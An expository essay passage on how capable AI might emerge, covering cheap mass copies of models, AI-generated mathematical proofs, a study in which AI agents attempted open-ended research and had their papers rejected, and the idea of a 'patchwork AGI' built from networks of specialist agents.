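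Once developers have trained a model, they can run many copies of it at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If this continued for ten years, developers could run about ten billion copies for each one they can run today. The estimate is uncertain, and the trend may not last. If we assume more cautiously that the cost of a given job falls to a quarter each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

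The future may well contain vast societies of AI agents, as Evans and colleagues expect. Among humans, social life came first and helped produce capable individuals, whereas a single capable AI system could produce the society. Because its members would share the same training, they would add speed and extra attempts but fewer new ideas than the same number of people.

### Solved theorems and rejected papers

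Mathematics is the field where AI has gone furthest with few inputs besides intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. They also cite hundreds of manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians need no laboratory or permission, and Lean can reject a faulty proof at once.

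Open-ended research is harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when the data in a table have changed in character. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

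The agents did all the engineering without help, except for one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question on this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

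The agents came up with early hypotheses similar to the researchers' own, but abandoned them after small, poorly designed tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The agents could also get reviews from other AI programs, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on.

The test shows fairly directly that the agents lacked the judgment to see which results mattered and when to start again, which most people would count as part of intelligence. They spent less than half of their budget for using the model, made poor use of the criticism they received, and could hand work to other agents. In this case, a more intelligent agent with the same resources would probably have done better, while a larger budget or more reviewers might have changed little.

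Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and they answered the questions in their own way. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much progress in AI comes from open-ended research and how much comes from improving scores on well-defined tests, where agents already do well.

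The successes in mathematics are compatible with the failures in research. The mathematical problems were already defined and a proof is either valid or not, whereas the research agents had to decide what would count as an answer.

### General capability spread over many agents

If no single system is good at everything, a network of specialists might be. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, calls this patchwork AGI. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One coordinates the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends.

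This example shows a division of tools more than of minds. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could attempt the whole report. In tests with language models, teams did help most with financial analysis, but the single agents used fewer tokens than the teams.

Tomašev and colleagues make a better argument, based on cost. A frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies will often use cheaper specialists that are good enough. Suppose 90% of requests need only a small model that costs one cent per request, and the rest need a large one that costs a dollar. Sending each request to the right model costs about 11 cents on average, compared with a dollar if the large model handled everything. If connecting agents becomes cheap enough, a general system could grow out of many such arrangements without anyone planning it. But the large model in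 this example could do every job alone, so the argument shows that a network may be more efficient, not that general capability requires one.

People may also be part of the network. Tomašev and colleagues say a patchwork AGI could hire human experts for narrow tasks or physical work while the AI agents set the goals. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that people who use phones and other connected devices will become part of a "global brain" once a very capable AI system is integrated with the leading apps and search engines. She thinks this is either true already or likely within about ten years. But exchanging information with a system doesn't make someone part of a mind, as critics of the extended mind have argued about notebooks. That exchange also doesn't show that the network could do what its strongest member can't.

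Genewein and colleagues leave open whether one system or many will become superintelligent first. They describe four routes to superintelligence: larger versions of present systems, new kinds of AI, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves itself. All four could proceed at the same time, and a collective could use each improved model as soon as it appeared.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a network as a patchwork AGI when it routinely solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. This test is fair only if the strongest member gets all the network's tools, data and computing power when it tries the problems alone.
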